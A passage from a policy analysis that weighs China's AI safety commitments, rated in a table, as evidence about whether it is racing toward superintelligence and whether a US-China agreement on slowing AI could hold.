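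Beijing could have had all three motives at once. Distrust or fear of dependence alone would have been enough to make it reject this plan, even if it had no wish to be first to superintelligence. Its response is therefore weak evidence of racing, with a likelihood ratio only a little above 1.

### Is an agreement with China worthless?

China has agreed to some things it first resisted, including the principle in the Lima statement, so agreement on narrow subjects is possible. But it has not made a promise that mattered to its AI developers, so it is unclear whether it would keep one. Its record on earlier promises is mixed, and it has sometimes broken them when it benefited from doing so and the penalty was small.

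The Center for American Progress argues that talks about slowing AI need only mutual self-interest, not trust. The two countries do have some shared interest. Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News that both want to avoid a catastrophe, but that their desire to compete makes "aggressive action together" very difficult (*Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026)). Paul Triolo told Forlini that Xi wanted a serious dialogue on the safety of frontier models, although the two governments still had no basic agreement on which models to test or how.

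Self-interest would not be enough to keep both sides to a deal if either could gain a lot by cheating. Goldstein and Salib want the United States to be ready to use "the threat of throttling", or holding China back, to encourage a deal. A similar threat could also help enforce one by adding the penalty that the existing commitments lack. But China could retaliate, and the United States would still have to detect cheating inside Chinese laboratories.

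The claim that an agreement would be worthless is therefore too strong, because the terms of a deal can change what China finds worthwhile, so its intentions are not all that matters. Sceptics have a stronger argument when they say that nobody has yet shown China would keep a promise about AI that required it to give up something it values.

### The evidence from each commitment

The table rates each commitment as evidence about the claim to which it is most relevant.

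| Commitment | Claim it bears on | Direction and strength | Main rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | China neglects safety | Against, very weak | Signing cost almost nothing and gave China a platform |
| Lima statement, 2024 | Agreement is worthless | Against, weak | Xi already wanted people to control his missiles |
| Companies' safety commitments, 2024 | China neglects safety | Against, weak | Good publicity, with no penalty for a breach |
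| CnAISDA, 2025 | China neglects safety | Against, weak | A way into international meetings |
| Testing by Shanghai AI Laboratory, since 2025 | China neglects safety | Against, moderate | Tests also help developers improve their models |
| Action Plan, 2025, and WAICO, 2026 | China neglects safety | Against, very weak | Customers abroad and influence over standards |
| AI dialogue and incident channel, 2026 | Agreement is worthless | Against, weak | Protection of the trade truce; warnings about American models |
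| Shenzhen understanding on military AI, 2026 | Agreement is worthless | Almost none either way | Its terms are too vague to restrict either army |

The commitments that are evidence either way all count against the claim that China is racing, but together they are weaker evidence than eight rows might suggest. They are not independent, because a wish to look responsible abroad could explain most of them. The testing is the main exception, because it takes skilled work and has produced results that someone seeking only publicity would have left out.

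China's commitments are at most weak evidence about whether it aims to be first or would exploit American restraint. To be stronger evidence, a commitment would have to limit what Chinese developers may build, and China has made no such commitment.

### Why China's intentions may change

Even an accurate account of China's aims in 2026 could soon be out of date. The case that China is not racing depends partly on its advisers' belief that AGI is not close. If Xi came to think that AGI was close and would give its owner decisive power, he would have a strong reason to race, though he would also have a strong reason to seek limits if he thought that nobody could control it. He might believe both, as Amodei does.

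People's views on slowing AI can change quickly as models improve. Amodei writes that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not learn much about the dangers from the weak models of the time. Three years later, he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of disaster. Chinese officials have also begun to write about self-improving AI and loss of control in much more concrete terms, though so far they have not called for slower development.

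China's intentions could also change with its means. If it had enough good chips of its own, it would no longer have to concentrate on cheap applications, and its leaders could decide to compete directly for the most powerful models. If the chip gap instead widened as much as Feith expects, they might come to favor strict international limits to slow the United States.

American conduct also affects the debate inside China. Samm Sacks of New America, a Washington think tank, told Transformer about a 2025 meeting in Shanghai where a Chinese participant said the opening line of the American AI plan, about a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safeguards. Ó hÉigeartaigh has warned that the race narrative could become self-fulfilling in this way. China's statements can have the same effect in Washington, where Bessent argued against a pause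 on the grounds that the Chinese would never agree to one.
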